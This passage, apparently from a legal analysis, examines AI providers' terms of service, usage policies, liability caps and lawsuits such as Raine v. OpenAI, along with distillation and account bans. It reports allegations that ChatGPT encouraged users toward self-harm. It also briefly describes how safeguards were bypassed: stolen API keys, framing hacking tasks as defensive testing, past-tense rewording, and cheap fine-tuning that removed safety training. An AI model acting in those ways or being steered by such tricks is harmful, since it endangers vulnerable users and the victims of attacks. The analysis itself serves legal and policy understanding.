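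A user can claim that the company failed to warn of a danger without having a professional relationship with it. Under US product liability law, the test is whether the warning would reach users and tell them enough to protect themselves. A line in a usage policy does this poorly, because hardly anyone opens the policy and the line is too general to tell a patient which part of an answer is dangerous. Under the *Restatement* on product liability, a warning also does not excuse a company that could reasonably have removed the danger from the design. OpenAI controls whether ChatGPT produces a medication schedule, so a court could ask why the company restricted such advice in its policy but did not change the product's behavior.

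Marketing can weaken a warning further. *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973) concerned a woman who died after taking an antibiotic that could cause a fatal blood disease. The maker had printed warnings for doctors, but its sales staff promoted the drug heavily. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the promotion had cancelled out the warnings. A patient who used ChatGPT because OpenAI advertised its health features could make a similar argument.

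Several plaintiffs are already raising these questions. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI's policy restricting advice that requires a license could hurt it in the first case, because the policy shows that the company knows some advice requires one. OpenAI could answer that it had told users to involve a doctor, and that the woman knowingly took a risk by changing her medication without one.

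That answer is somewhat persuasive, and a chatbot that refused every medical question would fail people who have no doctor to ask. But a useful warning would also have to state the specific danger of stopping the drug.

State governments are challenging the contrast between OpenAI's advertising and its small print. Eight attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable." Their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states never accepted OpenAI's terms, so its liability cap and arbitration clause give it no defense against them. Its disclaimers are still relevant to whether consumers were misled, but small print does not usually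 cure a misleading headline claim.

### The misuse defense in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework, encouraged him over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They call this the predictable result of deliberate design choices, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

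OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that if the death could be attributed to any cause, that cause was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT*).

EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* reports that OpenAI relied on rules that require a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protective measures. OpenAI's answer also cited a limitation of liability provision, under which users agree not to treat output as their only source of truth, according to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI was therefore using its terms as a contract, a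 warning and proof of misuse.

OpenAI also made arguments that do not depend on its terms. It said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint had quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

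Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI's filing blamed Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." He said the company had rushed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market without full testing. He also said it had twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If the family can prove the company made those changes, its design instructions conflicted with the rule it now cites against Adam.

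The argument about age is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI accepts users from 13 with a parent's permission, so a 16-year-old could breach the age rule only by lacking that permission. A company that doesn't check for permission can expect many teenagers to sign up without it. The eight attorneys general say the age rating of OpenAI's app is part of a false front of safety, and they accuse the company of failing to take proper steps to identify users who are children.

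After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). California bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) lets them use that evidence in a strict product liability claim, where it could help show that a safer design was possible.

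OpenAI has a better argument about bypassed safeguards. Someone who disguises the purpose of a request knowingly makes it harder for the company to recognize the danger. The family answers that the safeguards were easy to get around, and alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. If it did, OpenAI had the information it needed to act, however he phrased particular requests.

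### Does a ban show that the company foresaw the use?

A ban on using a chatbot for self-harm is strong evidence that the company expected some users to try, which makes it harder for OpenAI to call that use unforeseeable. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should count as the sole cause of the harm. The state's Supreme Court held in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972) that manufacturers must allow for what happens when people actually use their products, including the risk that a delivery truck will crash.

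There are good replies to the argument that prohibiting a use shows the company foresaw it. A company can foresee a category of conduct without foreseeing every way of doing it, and a particular way of defeating a safeguard might surprise even a careful company. Also, if plaintiffs could use every prohibition as an admission, lawyers might advise companies to write shorter and vaguer policies, and users would learn less about what is dangerous.

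Companies have less incentive to delete a ban on self-harm than it may seem, because plaintiffs rarely need the ban to prove that a company foresaw self-harm. They can point instead to the crisis messages the company trained its model to give, the monitoring it ran and its own safety research. The ban also doesn't prove by itself that the company was careless. It removes one defense, but the plaintiff still has to show a defect or a lack of care and a link to the death.

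A company might also argue that language models are too opaque for it to have foreseen a specific answer. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a model chooses certain words. But a company that knows it can't predict its model's answers has more reason to expect some harmful ones, particularly on subjects it has already listed as dangerous.

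Only the word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's answer conflicts with its policy. Defendants commonly plead defenses that contradict one another, and OpenAI's other defenses could survive even if that one failed. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed juries to reduce an award in a strict liability case by the injured person's share of fault. If a jury found an adult 30% responsible for a $2 million injury, he would recover $1.4 million. The policy would be relevant to his share of fault because it could show what he had been told. A jury would have to judge a 16-year-old's conduct by what is reasonable at his age, and it might be reluctant to assign him any fault.

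A ban counts for more against the company when someone has reported a breach of it. In the stalking case *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges that she named the user in a report to OpenAI and described in detail how he was breaking its usage policies, according to an extract from her complaint on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If so, she can use those policies to show what the company should have stopped. Knowledge of a danger can also increase the damages, since courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew of a danger and failed to warn about it, according to a presentation from George Mason University (2026).

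### The coordinated cases

No ruling on these defenses had come to light by early December 2026. On February 3, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve suits, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut. Judge Stephen Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all twelve cases until a coordinating trial judge took over. The pause kept both sides from pursuing challenges to each other's pleadings, which is one way to get an early decision on a defense.

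Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco in October, and it expects them to join the group. In one, the parents of Mathias Habib, who was 15 when he died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). If they can prove that the chatbot raised the subject, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that he broke a rule by asking about it. Garrett Works alleges that ChatGPT caused him to develop psychosis, and his lawyers say he wanted a reliable source of information. OpenAI could cite its clause against treating output as the only source of truth, but he could respond by pointing to how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT.

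The plaintiffs who survived may provide the clearest test of the terms as a contract. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are adults who used ChatGPT themselves and are suing for their own injuries. They cannot object that OpenAI is enforcing a contract against a child or a third party, so a judge would have to decide whether the liability cap and the no-reliance clause are valid against an injured adult.

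The court must also decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument and treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. If the California judge rules that ChatGPT is not a product, the plaintiffs still have their negligence claims. The strict rule on extraordinary misuse would then matter less, but foreseeability would still help determine whether OpenAI owed a duty of care and whether its conduct caused the harm.

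A federal court might address the question of warnings first. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Adams's son, alleges among other things that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's risks. Judge Seeborg let that case proceed in April. Daily Journal reported that he found "substantial doubt" that the state cases would settle everything in it, because the state case over Adams's killing does not focus on Soelberg's suicide.

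### Who is responsible for an output

All six providers in Pandit and colleagues' study make users responsible for outputs. That position has already failed in intellectual property cases in European courts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, trained the models on it and run them, while users who merely asked for the lyrics had not shaped the answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

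A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a similar view of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some early versions produced pictures with imitation Getty Images watermarks. Stability blamed users' prompts, but the judge in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reasoned that the company had trained the model and could have kept watermarked pictures out of the training data. She found only limited trademark infringement, and Getty lost most of the case for other reasons.

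Both rulings leave room for a company to blame users who worked hard to get a forbidden result. In its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI has argued that the newspaper obtained near-copies of its articles only through deceptive prompts that broke the terms. Perplexity, an AI search company, has similarly tried to defeat a copyright claim by blaming users' "atypical usage." Whether such a defense works should depend on evidence of how unusual the prompts were, and a company cannot settle that by putting a rule in its terms.

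When an AI agent acts on its own initiative, there may be no user misuse to prove. Besides their claims about chatbots, the eight attorneys general raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intentions. Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf. A user who gave a harmless instruction could argue that an action she neither asked for nor expected was not taken on her behalf.

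## Do usage policies stop misuse?

Companies use their usage policies to argue about blame after a harm, but they also present the policies as a way to prevent harm. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of openly released AI models, Meta pointed to Llama 2's usage policy, which prohibits certain high-risk uses.

A company can enforce its usage policy by suing people who break it or by controlling access to the model. Access control means training the model to refuse, filtering requests, and monitoring and closing accounts. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give the fullest analysis of legal enforcement. They observed that AI companies had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction for a breach of their terms. They suspect this is because the companies' legal case is too uncertain.

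### Is there anything to license?

Software licenses usually rest on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so its owner can attach conditions to that permission, and a user who breaks them may be infringing. A federal appeals court enforced an open-source license on that basis in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But a company gains nothing by threatening to withdraw permission that users don't need.

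Henderson and Lemley consider whether copyright protects an AI model's outputs and weights. US copyright protects human authorship, so text that a model writes probably has no copyright, and companies generally disclaim any rights in it or pass them to the user. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, come from an automated training process and work more like a procedure than a piece of writing. Copyright does cover a program's machine code, which is also made of numbers, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

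The training data also gives the company little basis for claiming copyright in the model. Most of the data belongs to other people, and copyright in a collection requires some creativity in choosing its contents, which scraping everything available on the internet lacks. The company probably owns the code that runs the model, but other programs can run the same weights. Courts have not settled whether weights can be copyrighted, so a company could still win that claim.

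### Contract claims and copyright law

Without copyright, a company would have to sue for breach of contract. It would have to prove that the user agreed to the terms, which xAI could not do in *Skaggs*. Even with that proof, federal copyright law can override, or preempt, a state-law claim that would create rights equivalent to copyright.

Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict the use of content. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a license that prohibited commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and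 the court held that copyright law overrode its contract claim because the claim was an attempt to control copying.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that collected and sold public posts. William Alsup, a California trial judge, held that X could not use standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to create a private copyright system for material it did not own.

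Henderson and Lemley expect the outcome to depend on the rule being enforced. A ban on using outputs to train a competing model is closest to *Genius*, because it restricts the copying of uncopyrightable text and restrains competition. A ban on impersonation or disinformation campaigns has a better chance because it concerns deception, not copying. They think a narrow, specific rule like this might survive, although Alsup's reasoning could threaten even that. Companies would therefore find it easier to defend rules that protect the public than rules that protect their business.

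A provider that proved a breach would still have to show what the breach had cost it. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 and uses a chatbot to write emails that cheat ten people out of $5,000 each. The victims have lost $50,000 and can sue for fraud, but the provider may have lost little more than the cost of investigating. An injunction ordering the subscriber to stop using the service would achieve little that closing the account would not. These limited remedies seem as good an explanation for the lack of lawsuits as any weakness in the legal theory.

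### People who never agreed

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. If a ChatGPT user posts a thousand answers online, a rival developer can download them and train a model on them without accepting OpenAI's terms. OpenAI might have a claim against the user, but Henderson and Lemley doubt it, since providers generally let people share outputs. They also point out that the user may be an individual or a small business with little money.

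A subscriber who tricks a chatbot into writing malware probably does not, by doing so, violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Companies once used the Act against people who merely broke a website's rules, until the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing access one legitimately has is not a violation.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model's refusals count as a lock, because people can get past them by arguing with the model or rewording a request in the past tense. The Copyright Office also takes the view that bypassing such guardrails is not circumvention under the Act. State law on interference with property is no better for providers, since in California it requires harm to the computers themselves.

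The provider's options therefore depend on how the person got to the model:

| Person | Breach of contract | Computer-misuse claim | Can the provider cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber who breaks the policy | Possible, with preemption in dispute | Weak since *Van Buren* | Yes |
| Intruder using a customer's credentials | Weak, since the customer made the contract | Strong | Yes, by replacing the credentials |
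| Banned user who returns under a false name | Stronger, for lying to get in | Plausible | Only after recognizing the user |
| Stranger who obtains outputs from a user | Usually none | Usually none | There is no account to close |

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over the misuse of an AI service, a case that falls in the second row. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group, which it calls Storm-2139, broke into customers' accounts, altered what the AI services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

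Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated February 27, names four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the group used stolen keys to send requests to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The group's software passed the requests through an intermediary server, could remove the data marking an image as AI-made, and produced thousands of harmful images.

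The complaint quotes Microsoft's customer agreement and code of conduct at length, but none of its seven claims is for breach of contract. They concern hacking, circumventing technical locks (two claims), trademark misuse, racketeering, interference with Microsoft's computers and interference with its customers' contracts. This makes sense because the people who had accepted Microsoft's terms were the customers whose keys the group had allegedly stolen.

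Microsoft sued three of the unidentified defendants for alleged unauthorized access even though, as far as it could tell, they had made no images that broke its rules. The alleged access would have been just as unlawful without a usage policy, although the policy helped Microsoft explain to the judge why the case mattered.

Microsoft's claims about technical locks are stronger than the ones Henderson and Lemley consider, because Microsoft relied mainly on a system of secret keys, which resembles an ordinary lock, and on software its own employees had written. Statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 alleged acts would total $500,000 to $6.25 million, and Microsoft would not have to prove actual loss. It is unclear whether Microsoft could collect from people in four jurisdictions.

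By Microsoft's own account, replacing the stolen credentials ended the use of those keys about three months before the company went to court. In its complaint, Microsoft dates the continuous abuse from at least July to September 2024, and it writes that the abuse would have continued if it had not replaced the credentials. The lawsuit did help Microsoft identify people, and after the seizure some members of the group began blaming one another in emails to its lawyers.

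Henderson and Lemley's observation therefore still holds in its narrow form. A provider has sought damages and won an injunction over misuse of its AI service, but no provider was known by early December 2026 to have sued a user for breaching its usage policy. Meta came close in June 2025, when it sued the company behind CrushAI, an app that makes fake nude images, but that suit was about advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, not the use of a Meta model.

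### Training a rival on Claude's answers

Providers have more money at stake in distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. In 2023, Stanford researchers showed how cheaply this could be done by training Alpaca, a small model based on one of Meta's, on a set of answers from an OpenAI model. Most providers prohibit using their outputs to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, and an FTC commissioner accused DeepSeek of competing unfairly.

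Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks. An investigator looking at one account at a time might see nothing odd, so detection depends on linking accounts.

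As far as public reports show, no lawsuit had followed by early December. Variant, an investment firm that wants distillation to remain legal, explains in *License to Distill* why one would be difficult, but concedes that Anthropic would have a strong claim against these three companies. It separates terms that restrict training from terms that restrict access, such as those against giving false account details and evading blocks. A court could treat a ban on training as an attempt to get copyright protection through a contract. That objection doesn't apply to lying to open an account, which has nothing to do with copying. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban may also be accessing the company's computers without authorization.

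Even a good access claim must identify a loss that the access itself caused, and X lost its contract claim in *Bright Data* partly because it identified no such loss. A distiller could also buy answers from a reseller without dealing with Anthropic. An American judgment against a Chinese laboratory would be hard to enforce.

When Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law governed the dispute. Variant reports that a federal court rejected the argument in March 2026 and returned the case to state court. To enforce its own terms, Anthropic would have to persuade a judge that copyright law does not override them, after arguing that it overrides Reddit's. Other AI companies that train on scraped websites have the same problem, and Henderson and Lemley suggest that they may prefer weak terms of service everywhere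 to strong ones that also bind them.

### What providers' reports show about bans

Closing accounts is much easier than suing, and companies do it on a large scale. Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed about 52,000 of the bans, and the company reversed about 1,700. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups.

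In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. It banned the accounts, built a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk) to spot similar activity, and passed technical details to the authorities. In November it reported a hacking campaign, detected in mid-September, that it attributed to the Chinese state. Investigators spent ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as they found them. The hackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with a few.

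In both cases the ban came after people had been harmed. It probably limited the damage, since the attackers lost a tool they were using, but nobody can tell from the reports how long they took to find another.

Readers cannot tell from the companies' reports how much misuse went undetected. A company that reports a thousand bans may have caught nearly every offender or only one in a hundred. If the number of bans doubles, misuse may have risen, detection may have improved, or the service may have gained users. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from appearing vigilant. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the chat logs.

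Banning an account also does not stop the person behind it from opening another. Anthropic says one network in the distillation campaigns ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost. An individual can return much more simply. OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 over violent conversations, and the following February that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company found out only after the attack that the shooter had opened a second account.

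Stricter monitoring would catch more dangerous users but also flag more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of a million users are planning something dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 dangerous users and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers then have to sort them, and they make mistakes too, as one allegedly did in *Doe v. OpenAI* by restoring the account of the man accused of stalking. Variant notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters flagged many requests that the company itself thought were almost certainly harmless.

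Monitoring also means reading people's conversations. Microsoft lets approved Azure customers with sensitive data modify its abuse monitoring, which is reasonable for a hospital or a law firm but leaves Microsoft less able to see how those customers use its service.

### Rules that the model does not follow

Chatbots often do things that their makers' policies prohibit. Henderson and Lemley report that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, although the policies restricted such use. Some companies had built no safeguards to enforce those rules.

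That finding needs some care because the policies mostly prohibit tailored advice *without review by a qualified professional*, and a model cannot verify whether a lawyer will check its draft. A refusal would block the lawyer along with the careless landlord. For the same reason, no filter can reliably stop fraudulent emails that look exactly like honest ones. A written policy can cover what people do with an output after they leave the chat, which is probably the best reason to have rules the model does not enforce.

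A provider cannot excuse misuse as undetectable when the request itself reveals the violation. xAI's policy prohibited depicting real people in a pornographic manner. Around the start of 2026, Grok nevertheless edited photos of women to undress them when X users asked it to, often in public replies. In mid-January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. The existing policy had not prevented the edits, so prevention depended on changing the product.

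Technical controls have their own weaknesses. Henderson and Lemley cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which less than a dollar spent on OpenAI's customization service produced a version of ChatGPT without its safety training. Microsoft describes several further safeguards on Azure, which check requests and answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content and look for repeated violations. Each gives the company another chance to catch a user whose request the model fails to refuse.

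### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's service. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot cut off their access or monitor their conversations. It has to rely almost entirely on license restrictions, which have less legal support than a chatbot's terms of service.

Many of these licenses forbid a long list of uses. One widely used license for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibits using the model for medical advice, and another prohibits using it to harass people. Meta's Llama 2 license prohibited using the model's output to improve any other language model. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to begin the names of models built on it with "Llama".

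To download Llama from Meta's official repository, a user has to click to accept the license, so Meta at least has a contract with that person. But people routinely upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the license altered or missing, and anyone who downloads one of those copies hasn't agreed to Meta's terms. An ordinary open-source license remains enforceable after such copying because the copyright behind it binds everyone. If weights have no copyright, the restrictions bind only the people who accepted them.

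Meta could do little when an early version of Llama spread beyond the researchers it was meant for. It sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

Stable Diffusion offers the clearest evidence on the usage rules themselves. People have openly used modified versions to make sexual images of others without their consent, and Henderson and Lemley found no case in which the model's maker sued them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images under California's unfair competition law, which did not require the city to have a contract with anyone.

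License restrictions probably influence businesses, which have lawyers and could lose customers or their reputation. Even a company that expected to win a lawsuit might avoid a forbidden use because of the legal fees. An anonymous person making fake nudes at home has none of these worries, so the restrictions work best on the users who were least likely to cause that kind of harm. Sites that host models can do more, by closing accounts and deleting files.

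### What a usage policy is good for

The policy does support the controls that work. A customer who has paid for a year could claim breach of contract if the company closed the account without giving a reason, and a published rule supplies one. In January 2024, for instance, OpenAI cited its policies when it banned a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate. In the EU, a company may generally need serious grounds to end an open-ended consumer contract without reasonable notice, and a clear rule that the user broke is better evidence of those grounds than a general right to terminate.

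A usage policy can also prohibit more than the law does. The First Amendment prevents American legislators from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private company can refuse to help produce them. Some people will obey a rule simply because it exists, since many regard contracts as binding whether or not a court would enforce them.

A published usage policy gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Critics could quote xAI's own policy on pornographic images while Grok was making them. Families suing OpenAI can likewise cite its ban on self-harm when the company blames a user for misuse. But these policies let a company act without obliging it to, so critics can embarrass a company that ignores its policy but usually cannot make it enforce the rules. Critics would be better informed if companies regularly published the number of bans under each rule and the number of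 repeat offenders.

The same vague rules can also deter responsible researchers. While researchers were investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, its terms included a threat to collect money from users who infringed copyright. The company removed the threat after the researchers objected. The policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits intentionally circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith testing. A careful university researcher may obey that rule even though a criminal will not. Researchers have asked companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to ban or sue people who test models responsibly, and companies have little reason to refuse.

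Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and they warn lawmakers against relying on license terms, as California's AI Transparency Act partly does. Legislatures have begun to prohibit the worst uses. The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It applies equally to paying subscribers and to people who downloaded an unlicensed copy of a model. Prosecutors still have to find the offender, which may require account records that only a provider keeps.

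## Do terms allocate risk better when the customer is a business?

A business that builds on Claude or ChatGPT accepts a different contract from a consumer subscriber's. The business contract is much better in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI promise to cover certain copyright claims against paying business customers but not against consumers. However, courts are more willing to hold a business to what it signed, and the business still bears most of the cost when the model gives a wrong answer.

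### Fewer protections

Judges assume that a company can read a contract, hire a lawyer, buy insurance and look for another supplier. They also worry that striking out a liability cap gives the customer protection it never paid for. A business can still argue that a term is unconscionable, but it rarely wins. One exception is *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), in which a California appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer against a farming company that had bought an unsuitable tomato-sorting machine.

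Many consumer protections don't apply to business customers. The EU's rules on unfair terms and digital services cover only people acting outside their trade, as does the fairness test in Britain's Consumer Rights Act. But Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires liability caps in a company's standard terms to be reasonable even when the customer is a business. Anthropic and OpenAI choose Irish law for British customers, which may take their contracts outside that Act. California's bar on capping liability for willful injury also protects businesses.

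Some business customers have no more bargaining power than a consumer. For example, a hypothetical freelance illustrator connects her website to Claude and has spent $15 so far. The business terms limit liability to the fees paid and have no $100 minimum, so her cap is $15, which is lower than the cap for someone using the free version of Claude.

### Who covers a copyright claim?

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 both cap each side's liability at twelve months' fees. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *OpenAI Business Terms* that the version dated January 1, 2026 has the same cap. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved a version of OpenAI's terms for federal agencies on April 30, 2026.

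| | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each side's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct | As for other businesses, and no cap for fraud or for negligent injury or death |
| Copyright claim over an output | Anthropic pays, without a cap | OpenAI pays, without a cap | OpenAI pays, without a cap |
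| Claims the customer must cover | Those about its inputs or breaches of usage rules | Those about its apps, inputs, outputs or breaches of contract | None |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration | Federal procedure for contract disputes |
| Material changes | 30 days after posting | At least 30 days' notice | Both sides must sign |

Suppose a company that pays Anthropic $60,000 a year has Claude write a brochure, and a publisher wins $300,000 because one passage copies its book. If the company followed the rules, Anthropic owes the whole $300,000. If the brochure instead contains a wrong price that costs the company $300,000, Anthropic's liability is capped at $60,000, and it probably owes nothing because it never promised accuracy. It makes sense for Anthropic to bear the copyright risk, because it chose the training data, which the customer cannot inspect. Most of the generative AI terms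 that Newman and Sawicki studied make the user pay for copyright claims instead.

Neither company's promise covers a customer who knew or should have known that an output was infringing, supplied infringing material, or used an output as a trademark. OpenAI's promise also does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. Nor does it cover test versions of its products or a feature that creates synthetic voices.

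The exclusion for edited outputs matters more, because most businesses edit what a model writes. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's changes, so correcting a typo should not affect coverage. OpenAI does not cover outputs that the customer modified or combined with anyone else's products. Read literally, that exclusion removes the protection from almost every company that puts OpenAI's model into its own app, though a court would probably avoid a reading that left the promise covering almost nothing.

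For other claims about outputs, the customer has to cover OpenAI instead, because OpenAI's contract defines "Customer Content" to include the model's answers and makes the customer responsible for third-party claims about that content. If a company's chatbot defames someone and the victim sues OpenAI, the company has to reimburse OpenAI, without a cap. Anthropic asks for less, since its customers cover claims about their inputs and about breaches of its rules by them or their users.

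Buying through a cloud company can change these promises. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers many companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude there directly, under a copy of its commercial terms dated August 18, 2025, with the same indemnity and cap. AWS is the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models and refers customers to each model's license. The Qwen3 models come "as is" under an open-source license with no promise to cover copyright claims, so a customer who wanted that protection would need a separate promise from AWS.

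### What the provider can still change alone

Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting a new version and waiting 30 days, or immediately if the change responds to a change in the law. It also makes its usage policy and other documents part of the contract. It promises not to apply changes retroactively, a promise missing from its US consumer terms. This avoids much of the problem that led a court to reject Blockbuster's arbitration clause. Anthropic has also added a sentence saying that neither side counts as the drafter. This helps only Anthropic, because California courts normally interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it.

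OpenAI gives up more of its power to change the terms when the customer is a business. Later changes do not affect existing disputes or orders that the customer signed, and OpenAI cannot materially weaken its copyright promise without the customer's written agreement. A small company that ordered through a web page has no signed order, so it gets only the protections for existing disputes and the copyright promise.

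These limits leave a gap for new products. ConductAtlas recorded that on September 30, 2026, OpenAI added rules for "dots," its autonomous agents, to the product terms that override its main agreement. Customers must give the agents clear instructions, set limits on them, review what they do and take responsibility for what they buy. A company that signed its order a year earlier accepts these duties the first time it uses a dot.

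### From provider to deployer to customer

A deployer's loss depends on its contracts with both its provider and its customers. Suppose a payroll-software company's chatbot, built on a provider's model, tells 500 small firms the wrong tax deadline. Each firm pays a $1,000 penalty, for a total of $500,000. The payroll company caps its liability to each firm at the firm's $240 annual fee, or $120,000 in all. The provider caps its liability to the payroll company at the $60,000 the company pays it each year.

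| What the courts decide | Customers bear | Payroll company bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider is liable, both caps hold | $380,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Provider is liable, only its cap holds | $0 | $440,000 | $60,000 |
| Provider is not liable, payroll company's cap holds | $380,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Provider is not liable, payroll company's cap fails | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |

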